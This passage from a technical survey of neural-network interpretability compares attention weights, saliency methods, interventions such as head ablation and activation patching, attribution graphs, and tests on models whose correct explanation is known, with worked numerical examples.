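Bastings and Filippova think the dispute overlooked a simpler solution, saliency methods. Most of the papers were meant to show a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction, and saliency methods are designed to do this. They follow the computation from the input words to the chosen output, while an attention weight describes one step, where the hidden states may already mix several words. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves.

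The methods fall into three families. Gradient methods calculate how the output responds to small changes in each word's vector. Propagation methods distribute the output backwards through the layers according to fixed rules. Occlusion methods erase each word in turn, which takes $n+1$ forward passes for $n$ words.

Gradient-based methods can measure either sensitivity or saliency. For example, a model with the output $3a+b$ and the input $a=0$, $b=5$ has gradients of 3 and 1, so it is more sensitive to $a$. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives saliencies of 0 and 5, which correctly assign the whole output to $b$.

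Gradients can also be zero when an input has already had its full effect. Suppose the output equals $x$ up to $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$, the gradient is 0, although the input matters. Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline, here 0, to the actual input. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives 1, the full change in the output.

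Bastings and Filippova consider the fact that attention is easier to extract a weak argument for it, because a gradient takes one line of code and most of the other methods need at most one forward and one backward pass. They add that attention is still worth studying for its own sake and may suit other users and purposes. They cite an experiment in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster.

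They show that saliency scores address the developer's question more directly than attention weights do, but not that the scores are correct. They acknowledge that some saliency methods have proved unreliable, and that erasing words can produce unnatural inputs whose effects are hard to interpret. One score per word also can't fully explain how a nonlinear model combined the words.

### Attention as an ingredient

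More recent methods use attention weights as only part of an explanation. Eggen and colleagues multiply each weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight, set negative gradients to zero and average the results over all heads and layers. If three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and gradients of 0.1, 0.5 and −2, they score 0.06, 0.15 and 0, so the token with the largest weight no longer ranks first. The third token scores 0 even though its original product, −0.2, is the largest in magnitude, because the method keeps only evidence in favour of the output.

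They then calculate Shapley values, which average how much a token adds to every possible group of other tokens. In the simplest version, a group's value is the sum of the scores between the classification token and the group's members. A token therefore adds its own score to any group it joins, so its Shapley value equals that score. In this version, the improvement over raw attention must come from the gradients.

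Eggen and colleagues report that comparisons with established methods on standard benchmarks support including attention in this way. They also state that the method's values are faithful to a simplified calculation, and describe the model only as far as that calculation approximates it.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to turn attention into explanations. For each token, each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer supplies two numbers, the attention from the classification token to that token and the attention in the opposite direction. From these 24 numbers, ExpNet learns to predict which words human annotators would mark as reasons for the label. For two of the three tasks, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotated the training examples, and people annotated the test examples. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third.

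| Method | Sentiment | Grammaticality | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best established method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

These F1 scores measure agreement with the annotators. ExpNet scores highest on every task, but the comparison favours it because the number of tokens it marked could vary from text to text, while the established methods always marked a fixed number, such as 15 for grammaticality. This may be why all the established methods did worse than random selection on that task. On a measure that depends only on how a method ranks the tokens, some gradient-based methods beat ExpNet on grammaticality and hate speech.

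Agreement with annotators measures plausibility. Mihaila chooses this standard, citing the problems with removing words from text, and describes the outputs as explanations aligned with how annotators reason. If BERT classified a post as hateful because of an irrelevant word, an explainer that highlighted a slur in the post would score higher than one that highlighted the irrelevant word.

ExpNet's inputs show the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. In the last layer, attention from other tokens to the classification token changes only those other tokens' final states, which the classifier never uses, so half of ExpNet's 24 input numbers cannot have affected the prediction. Yet on hate speech, a version of ExpNet that used only those 12 numbers agreed with the annotators better than the full version did (0.503 compared with 0.473).

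## Changing inputs and internal states to check a reading

An attention map or a list of active neurons suggests which parts of the input or network a prediction depended on. To test this, an analyst changes one of those parts, runs the model again and compares the outputs. The test is informative only if the analyst decides beforehand which part to change, what to replace it with and how the output should differ if the reading is right.

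For example, XLNet's attention map suggests that it relied on age when it predicted that the 83-year-old heart patient would die. That reading leads to a different prediction for each kind of intervention.

| Intervention | What should happen if XLNet relied on age |
|---|---|
| Lower every age in the record by 20 years | The predicted risk changes, and by more than after changing a field that received little attention |
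| Delete all age tokens | The model separates old from young patients less well |
| Block attention from the classification token to the age tokens | The predicted risk depends less on age |
| Remove a head that attends to age | The predicted risk depends less on age |
| Copy an internal state from the run with the lower ages into the original run | The predicted risk moves towards the younger patient's |

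These interventions can test whether part of the input or internal state is necessary or sufficient for a prediction. The part is necessary if disrupting it alone changes the prediction. It is sufficient if inserting it into a run that gave a different answer produces the prediction. For example, if a model approves a loan application but rejects it when only the credit score is changed, the original score was necessary for approval. To test whether that score is also sufficient, the analyst would insert it into a rejected application and see whether the model approves it.

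### Replacing one field of a loan application

Spaeh and colleagues tested the effect of the credit score by replacing its value in the input. The attention step that blends each event's twelve context fields had given the credit score 95% of its weight, and replacing the score lowered the predicted probability of acceptance from 1.00 to zero.

The team tested 48 positions per log, replacing one field at a time at each position and recording how far the predicted probability fell. The table shows the results for the two loan logs.

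| Log | Fields | Most-attended field was the most damaging | Chance rate | Average fall after replacing that field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPI-2012 | 5 | 94% | 20% | 0.79 |
| BPI-2017 offers | 12 | 83% | 8.3% | 0.34 |

Replacing a field that received a median amount of attention had no measurable effect. With 48 positions, the 95% confidence interval for the 83% figure is about 70% to 91%, which is far above chance.

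How far the probability falls depends on the replacement value. On the offers log, it fell by only 0.34 on average, although the model had been confident at these positions. Some replacements were probably too similar to the originals to matter, since swapping one good credit score for another should not turn an acceptance into a refusal. Drawing several replacements for each position would show how often this happens.

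Probability is also insensitive when a model is nearly certain. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference, the difference between the scores of two answers before the softmax. If the difference between "accepted" and "refused" fell from 10 to 6, a model choosing only between the two would still give "accepted" a probability of 0.998. The fields with median attention may therefore have had effects that the probabilities could not show.

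On two logs of building permits, the match between attention and damage was weaker, though still above chance. These logs had less of a pattern to detect, since attention stayed nearly even across the fields and the model became more accurate when the team trained it without any context fields, by 1.0 percentage points on one log and 3.8 on the other.

Spaeh and colleagues also compared attention with mutual information, which measures how strongly a field is associated with the next activity in the data. The rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.37 to 0.63 across the four logs. BPI-2012 has only five context fields, so the overlap they report there between the five most informative and the five most attended fields was guaranteed.

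Retraining a model without a field tests how well it can predict from the others, whereas replacing the field's value tests whether an already trained model depends on it. On the offers log, accuracy fell by 18.0 points without context fields but by only 2.9 points with just the categorical ones. The credit score is presumably a numerical field, so other fields seem to contain much of the same information. A model trained with the credit score can still depend on it.

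The replacement test covers only the step that blends the fields. It suits that step well because each field still has its own token and no earlier layer has mixed them. Spaeh and colleagues displayed the main network's attention for one case with 15 events but did not test it this way. In the last layer, the prediction position attends to, among others, two earlier steps that finalised the application. The team could have tested whether those steps mattered by replacing them or blocking attention to them.

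They also report that, in three logs with long cases, 47% to 59% of the main network's attention goes to events at least four positions back, and they take this to confirm that the model uses more than the most recent events. But a head that spreads its attention evenly would put about 50% there in a case of 20 events and 70% in a case of 44, the average lengths in two of these logs, so the reported share is no higher than evenly spread attention would give. Changing the early events would test directly whether the model uses them.

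### Removing token types and retraining

*Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (Ouyang, Chen and Epps, 2026) tested a ranking of token types by removing some of them. Eleven people wore glasses with sensors for about 12 hours in total while they read, wrote or used a laptop. The model received the events in each two-second window and predicted whether the wearer was switching tasks. Three of the ten event types were for head movement, and the other seven were for blinks, rapid eye movements and pupil size.

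Ouyang and colleagues ranked the event types by attribution instead of raw attention. They applied integrated gradients to the attention weights, with zero attention as the baseline, so the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output with no attention. In an ordinary transformer, other attention heads and the residual connection would still pass on information if one head's attention were zero. They therefore used a single attention head and removed the residual connection around it. With zero attention, the output was always 0.424. In one window, a long period without head movement contributed −0.423, lowering the output to 0.001.

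The team trained 165 models, 15 with each of the 11 participants held out, and averaged the attributions. The event types with the largest total attributions by magnitude were a still head (−0.348), accelerating head movement (0.286) and decelerating head movement (0.157). The attributions were consistent across models, but that does not show they are correct. To test the ranking, the team trained new models on only some of the event types. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random window with a task switch higher than a random window without one, where 0.5 is chance.

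| Event types in the input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Still head only | 0.891 |
| All three head types | 0.906 |
| Still head, blink and absence of rapid eye movement | 0.900 |
| The seven eye types | 0.776 |
| All ten | 0.909 |

The head events are sufficient for nearly the full performance, and no model without them came close. This supports the ranking of event types, but it doesn't show how the original 165 models used them. A new model trained only on eye events learns to use those events as fully as it can, which the original models didn't have to do. The third row also shows that an event type with a high attribution can be replaceable. Accelerating head movement had the second-highest score, but a model without it reached 0.900.

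The event types also contain overlapping information. The head is either still or moving, so the start and length of a still period indicate when it moved. People had labelled the task switches from visible behaviour, which often included head movements, so the importance of head events partly reflects how the labels were made.

Deleting all head events from the input would test the original models more directly. But every real window contains head events, so the input would be unlike anything in the models' training data. If performance then fell, the cause could be either the missing information or the unfamiliar input. Retraining avoids this problem, but it tests a different model.

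Replacing a value can create unnatural inputs too. Lowering every age in the heart patient's record by 20 years still gives a plausible patient, but lowering them by 70 would give a 13-year-old with a stent. The model's prediction for that patient would be little evidence of how it uses age in adults.

### Blocking attention between positions

Blocking attention uses masking to cut the connection between chosen positions in chosen layers, without changing the input. Wu and colleagues used the same masking in LayerCake to suppress whole token types.

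In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this method to study how two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts. For each model, they collected about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which it completed with "Apple". They then blocked the last position from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

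Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to collect information about the relation ("is owned by") before information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues used further interventions to find out what happens to the subject in between. They read the hidden state at the subject's last token with the logit lens and measured the share of the top 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling the early feed-forward layers at that token reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%. They conclude that early feed-forward layers add facts about the subject to its last token, and that attention heads in later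 layers extract the requested fact.

To test the last step, they checked whether any attention layer's output at the last position had the model's answer as its top word. In GPT-2, this happened for 68.2% of prompts, but only 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject. Together, these interventions support a claim about how the models compute an answer, which a map of the last position's attention could not do.

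The account fits some models better than others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-based models but finds that models based on Qwen, a family of open language models, rely more on attention. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts the blocking method to Mamba models, which have no softmax attention.

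Blocking can miss a dependence because information can take another route. If the classification token cannot attend to "83" in layer 4, it may already have received the age in layer 2, or may get it from a neighbouring token that already has it. Geva and colleagues blocked several consecutive layers to reduce this leakage, but acknowledge that it can still happen. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, blocks windows of layers for a similar reason, and in some tests blocks every layer.

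Blocking can also exaggerate a dependence, because the softmax redistributes the blocked attention to other tokens. A control should therefore block different connections in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) does this for heads that seem to link a cultural item to its associated identity. It compares blocking that link with blocking the link to an unrelated identity, and also blocks the original link in the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares ten kinds of connection, for example to test whether the marker of an answer option draws on the option's name or its description.

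The choice of examples and measure also affects the result. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) mainly tests examples the model already answers correctly, because the effect of blocking is hard to interpret when the original answer is wrong. Such tests therefore provide little evidence about what causes errors, such as XLNet's false alarms. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) warns that percentage changes in log probability make confident models look more sensitive. A fall of 0.5 is a 50% change from a log probability of −1.0 but a 500% change from −0.1.

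### Removing a head

To test whether a head matters, an analyst replaces its output and keeps the rest of the network. The simplest replacement is zero. Other options are the head's average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input. These replacements can give very different results.

Suppose a head adds 6 to every smoker's risk score and 4 to every non-smoker's, and half of the patients smoke. For a smoker, replacing the head's output with zero lowers the score by 6, replacing it with the average of 5 lowers the score by 1, and replacing it with a non-smoker's output lowers the score by 2. Only the last two drops reflect the effect of smoking on the head's output. Of the 6-point drop, 5 points come from removing the average output, which the later layers were trained with. *reward-lens* (2026) classifies replacement with zero as outside the model's normal range by construction,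 and suggests it when no contrasting input is available.

Other heads may also compensate for a removed one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a task in which a language model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Certain heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers removed one of them, a backup head that had contributed little before took over some of the copying. In another study they cite, compensation made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2.0 to an answer's score would lower the score by only 0.6.

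If removing a head has little effect, that does not prove the head contributed little in the original run, because backup heads may have compensated. To check, the analyst can remove the suspected backup heads at the same time, or hold later components at their recorded outputs so that they can't react. Some heads push the output away from the right answer, so removing them improves performance. A group of heads can then appear to account for a model's entire performance only because the analyst left out the heads that lower it.

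### Copying activations from one run into another

Activation patching replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a procedure that has five steps when applied to the heart patient.

1. Prepare two versions of the record that differ only in the patient's age, 83 in one and 63 in the other.
2. Run the model on the first version and save its internal states.
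3. Run the model on the second version, but overwrite one state, such as the classification token's hidden state after layer 4, with the saved one.
4. Compare the output with the outputs of the two ordinary runs.
5. Repeat this for other layers, positions or heads.

If $y$ is the difference between the scores for "death" and "survival", the effect of the patch is

$$\frac{y_{\text{patched}}-y_{63}}{y_{83}-y_{63}}$$

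An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the older patient's prediction. If the ordinary runs give 2.0 for age 83 and −1.0 for age 63, and the patched run gives 1.4, the effect is 0.8. This would suggest that by layer 4, the classification token holds most of the information about age that affects the prediction.

A patching result applies only to the difference between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the states that represent the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that represent the language. Neither comparison finds components that respond the same way to both of its inputs. A comparison between ages 83 and 63 would likewise miss a component that treats all adults alike, even if the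 prediction depends on it.

The direction of copying determines what the patch tests. Denoising copies a state from the run with the behaviour of interest into the other run, to test whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies in the opposite direction, to test whether the original state is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests disagree when components work together or can replace each other.

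Suppose state A represents one condition and state B another. In the first row below, the model predicts a high risk only if both conditions are present, as with the two drugs that are dangerous together. In the second row, either condition is enough.

| How the model combines A and B | Restore A alone in the low-risk run | Disrupt A alone in the high-risk run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are required | No effect | High risk disappears |
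| Either is enough | High risk appears | No effect |

An analyst who uses only one direction would miss A in one of these two cases. The second row also describes backup heads, which are the reason removing a single head can have so little effect.

Restoring a late state can also succeed without showing where or how the model computed the answer. For example, copying the final hidden state at the prediction position always restores the prediction completely, because everything that earlier layers computed has already contributed to that state.

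*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises researchers who call a component *the* mechanism because patching it changes a model's behaviour. Other components may be able to produce the same change, and the model may not need the patched one. As a practical step, the paper recommends testing both whether a component can produce the change and whether the model needs it. But it argues that a claim of necessity for one particular input also requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed.

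*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a copied state may not fit its new context. For example, a hidden state from the 83-year-old's run could contain other details that conflict with the rest of the 63-year-old's record. According to the book, the evidence for a mechanism is strong if restoring the proposed components brings the behaviour back, removing them destroys it, a simpler substitute preserves it, and the results hold on new examples. Patching unrelated states provides a further control.

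Each patch requires its own forward pass. Testing every token's hidden state after every layer of a BERT-base model would take 6,144 runs for one patient's 512-token record. In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) instead estimate the importance of components from recorded states, which they say is about 100 times faster than typical patching. Their tool shows a head's estimated contributions next to its attention map. These estimates can help an analyst choose which components to patch, but they don't replace an intervention.

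### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model's many components each contributed to one prediction. Researchers at Anthropic introduced these graphs for language models in 2025. To make one, researchers first build a replacement model, in which small networks called transcoders imitate the feed-forward layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few active features at a time, but it learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input.

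For a single prompt, the graph then connects the input tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the weight of each arrow as how much one of these contributes to another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to images and text. A graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes to compute on one H100, a powerful data-centre processor, so drawing graphs for a large random sample of predictions would take a lot of computing time.

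The arrows describe the replacement model, which only approximates the original. An analyst can test an arrow by changing the source feature in the original model and checking whether the target and the output change as the graph predicts.

Researchers can also test whether sparse features capture what a task requires. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) tests sufficiency by replacing the original activation $a$ with $\hat a$, the version rebuilt from the features. It tests necessity by keeping only the average activation plus the part that the features failed to rebuild, $a-\hat a$. If one entry of an activation is 5, its rebuilt value is 4 and its average is 1, the first test uses 4 and the second uses $1+(5-4)=2$. If the model still performs the task in the second test, the features are not necessary, and an explanation based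 on them leaves out information that is enough for the task.

These graphs are particularly weak at explaining attention. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies them to an image generator, records the attention weights and treats them as constants, as earlier work on language models did. The graph can therefore show what information passed through attention, but not why the model attended to one position rather than another. For example, if a patient's age made a head attend to a cancer diagnosis, the graph could show the contribution of the diagnosis, but not that age made the head attend to it.

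A single arrow in the graph can also combine the effects of many attention heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that dozens of attention components can influence one connection, and proposes further training to make attention sparse. This could make the graph easier to read, but the graph would then describe the retrained model rather than the original.

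*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) looks for the cause of the attention itself. Before the softmax, and leaving aside the usual scaling, a head's score for a pair of positions is

$$x_d^{T}\,\Omega\,x_s,\qquad \Omega=W_QW_K^{T}$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the states at the receiving and the attended position, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. Each state is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the score can also be split into their contributions. The paper's method, ACC++, looks for a small set of these contributions without which the head would no longer attend to that position. If an earlier head supplied 5 points of a score of 6, for example, removing its contribution would leave a score of 1. ACC++ starts from components that directly affect the answer and repeats the search through earlier layers until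 it finds no further causes.

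## Models whose correct explanation is known in advance

Interventions can show that part of a model matters for a prediction, but nobody has a complete and correct explanation of an ordinary model to check other explanations against. Explanation methods often disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four attribution methods to one sentence that a BERT model had classified by sentiment. The word "eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from the fourth. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names would not know which method to believe.

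Researchers can avoid this problem by working with models whose correct explanation they already know. They can train a model on data in which a planted clue determines the label, build a network that follows a chosen algorithm, or use a task so small that they can trace the whole computation.

### Shortcuts planted in the training data

A shortcut is a simple rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues planted artificial shortcuts in three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They copied real examples, inserted invented tokens at random positions and set each copy's label to match the tokens. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

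In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, that token counted only if a second invented token was also present. In the third, the order of two invented tokens determined the label, and neither indicated it on its own.

The team then checked that the models used the shortcut. On new examples containing the shortcut, the BERT models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same examples, so the other words did not help predict the label.

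A good method should rank the planted tokens above all others. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT, as a range over the three datasets.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token as baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
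| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

LIME masks random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. In the easiest test, where the correct explanation was a single token, it identified that token almost perfectly, but it did worse when the explanation was a pair of tokens.

On BERT, multiplying the gradient by the input worked much worse than using the plain gradient, although it is better in theory. On an LSTM the order was mostly reversed, and gradient times input found every single-token shortcut. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, lowered the score to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance, but these gaps are large. These results qualify the earlier advice to use saliency methods instead of attention,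 since a badly chosen saliency method can miss the only words that matter.

### Planted words and attention weights

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on attention weights. They used a BiLSTM with one attention layer, much like the models in the 2019 dispute. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative.

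The labels in the beer reviews must be random so that only the articles carry any information about them. In an earlier test, other researchers used pictures of dogs and birds whose backgrounds indicated the label, and assumed that their model relied on the backgrounds. Zhou and colleagues found that a model could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone, so the correct explanation was not known.

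The model was over 97% accurate, but the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention.

In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were all replaced with a randomly chosen article. Each group made up about 4% of the words. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, but with a standard deviation of 25.7 points across runs. When they were in the second half, they received 12.0%, and the uninformative articles received about 12.6%.

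The BiLSTM may have copied the articles' identity into nearby hidden states, as in the earlier experiments on recurrent models. Even so, a reader of the attention map would have missed the only words that mattered. The same failure could occur in a transformer, though this experiment doesn't show how common it is.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an analysis method before applying it to a real model. The developer first trains a model that must use a known feature, then checks whether the method finds that feature.

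### Compiled transformers and known circuits

A planted shortcut determines which words matter, but not how the network processes them. *Tracr* (2023), a compiler, also specifies the processing by turning human-readable code, written in a language called RASP, into transformer weights. Researchers know what every component of the resulting model is for, so they can use it as a test case.

Suppose a program calculates what share of a patient's events so far are insulin prescriptions. One head can do this by spreading its attention evenly over all events, with a value of 1 for insulin and 0 for everything else. For a patient with three insulin prescriptions among 12 events, the head outputs 0.25. The head does the whole calculation even though its attention map is flat, so an explanation method that dismissed it for that reason would fail the test.

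The paper acknowledges that compiled models are limited in expressivity, efficiency and realism, and that a full language model will probably never be compiled this way. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tries to make the test cases more realistic by training the weights instead of compiling them, while keeping the circuit known. It trains a transformer so that swapping its internal states changes the output as the chosen algorithm requires, and so that components outside the intended circuit have no effect.

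The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes an InterpBench model alongside ordinary language models. One part compares methods for finding the components (such as attention heads) and connections that matter most for a task. The best methods estimated the effects of interventions or learned which connections could be removed. Another part tests methods for finding a given variable in the hidden states, where sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. For the ordinary models, the benchmark uses interventions to test a proposed circuit because there is no known circuit to compare it with.

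### A transformer small enough to draw

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its hidden states, queries, keys and values all have two entries, so every internal vector can be plotted as a point on a plane. The model reads up to eight tokens, each a number from 0 to 10 or a plus sign. After a plus sign, it must output the most recent even number. Training took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop, after which the model made almost no errors.

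The paper follows the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + through the model. The correct next token is 6.

1. **Starting vectors.** Each token's vector is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. The even numbers lie well apart, the odd numbers are bunched together, and the plus sign is far from both. The model never has to retrieve an odd number, so it has little need to tell them apart. The position vectors shift each point slightly, in order from first to last.
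2. **Queries and keys.** The query at the final plus sign has larger dot products with the keys of even numbers than with those of odd ones. Later positions also score higher, so 6 beats both 4s and gets the most attention.
3. **Values.** The head's output is almost a copy of the value vector for 6.
4. **Output.** The residual connection adds this output to the plus sign's starting vector. The sum lands in the region of the page where the remaining layers predict 6.

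At the first plus sign, the only earlier even number is 4, and the same steps correctly give 4.

In this model, the attention map correctly shows where the answer came from. The model has only one layer, so no earlier head has mixed information between positions, and attention to the position of 6 can only retrieve that token and its position. There is also no other head that could supply a different answer.

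Even so, the attention map leaves out part of the explanation. The plus sign's starting vector is already in the region where the model predicts even numbers before attention adds anything. The residual path therefore supplies the information that the answer is even, and attention determines which even number it is.

Mahajne and Moldwin analysed one model trained from one random initialisation, and they note that other training runs might arrange the points differently. They show what the feed-forward network and output layer predict at each point on the page, but they don't explain each neuron's role.

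### Rebuilding a graph search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) analysed a deeper transformer. They gave it a list of one-way links between numbered points, along with a start and a goal, and it had to output the next point on a path to the goal. The same task can be written as a logic puzzle, such as using statements like "If Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded" to prove that Alice can shiver.

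The model had six layers with one head each. When trained on graphs that gave simple tricks no advantage, it became almost perfectly accurate. Saparov and colleagues then reconstructed its computation for individual inputs in five steps:

1. Run the model and record its activations, attention weights and output scores.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight at the final position to zero, then to a large value. Keep the weights whose change clearly lowers the score of the model's answer.
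3. Do the same in earlier layers, and keep the weights that affect either the answer or the important attention weights in the last layer.
4. Change individual points and positions in the input to find out which of them caused each important attention weight.
5. Connect the attention steps explained in this way into a chain from the input to the output.

The chains suggest an algorithm that searches from every point at once. The vector for each point stores a set of points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges these sets. If a path runs from A through B, C and D to E, and each point's vector already records the next point, the first merge adds C to A's set and E to C's set. Merging those two sets then adds E to A's set. In principle, the distance covered can double with each layer.

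The team looked for this algorithm in 2,000 unseen inputs. It accounted for almost all examples in the trained models, but the method did not find it in an untrained model. The untrained model is an important control because sparse autoencoders found readable features even in random networks.

The trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have. Saparov and colleagues use this to explain why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could manage searches of 13 and 14 steps but no longer ones. They acknowledge that the models may also use other algorithms or tricks on some inputs. Their analysis would not identify these, because it discards attention steps that do not fit the proposed algorithm.

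They also found that a very small attention weight can carry the information. In some layers, a position attended strongly to every token except the one that mattered. With four tokens, weights of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) identify the fourth token as clearly as weights of (0, 0, 0, 1) do, provided later layers can detect which value is missing. An analyst who looked only for large weights would miss that token. The procedure therefore raises each weight as well as setting it to zero.

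### Predicting how 270 models treat unfamiliar brackets

Researchers usually use known-answer tests to check whether an explanation identifies the right mechanism. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether attention patterns on familiar inputs could predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar ones.

The models classified strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly, because every training string either passed both or failed both. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The string "())(" passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule at its third bracket. The unfamiliar test strings passed only the counting rule, so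 each model's answers showed which rule it followed.

The team trained 270 transformers with one to three layers and two or four heads per layer, varying the random starting weights, the data order and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings but differed widely on unfamiliar ones. Sixty-six accepted every unfamiliar string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires.

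Another 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from an early stage of training. Testing these models only on familiar strings would not have revealed the rule.

To predict each model's rule, the researchers looked at attention from the end-of-sequence token, where the model makes its prediction. A bracket counts as a violation if, at that point in the string, there have been more closing than opening brackets. They called a head hierarchical if its attention weights cleanly separated violations from other brackets in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. Some of these heads always attended more to violations. A more common kind, called sign-matching,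 attended to violations if the final bracket was a violation and to the other brackets if it was not.

One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings had such a head. The other 32% may have used nearly even attention, which can be enough for bracket tasks, as Wen and colleagues had proved.

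Li and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out models. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance.

| Information used | New models, familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
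| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar models have already been tested, the number of layers and the weight decay predict a model's behaviour better than its attention does. Attention is more useful for an unfamiliar combination of settings. It also helped to distinguish models with the same number of layers and weight decay.

### What happened when the team removed the patterns

Li and colleagues tested whether these attention patterns caused the behaviour by making every head spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On unfamiliar strings, models whose heads attended to violations became less likely to follow the nesting rule, while models with sign-matching heads became more likely to follow it. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

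The team concludes that an attention pattern can predict a rule while working against it. However, for this comparison they sorted heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, while the predictions used behaviour on familiar strings. A quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to attending to violations on the unfamiliar strings. When the team sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing the patterns tended to reduce nesting behaviour for both kinds of head. The patterns used for prediction therefore seem to have supported the rule more often than the headline result suggests.

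In the same experiment, the effects of ablation on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. A head that seems unnecessary in ordinary tests may therefore matter a great deal on unusual inputs, perhaps because the backup heads that compensate for its loss on familiar inputs fail on unfamiliar ones.

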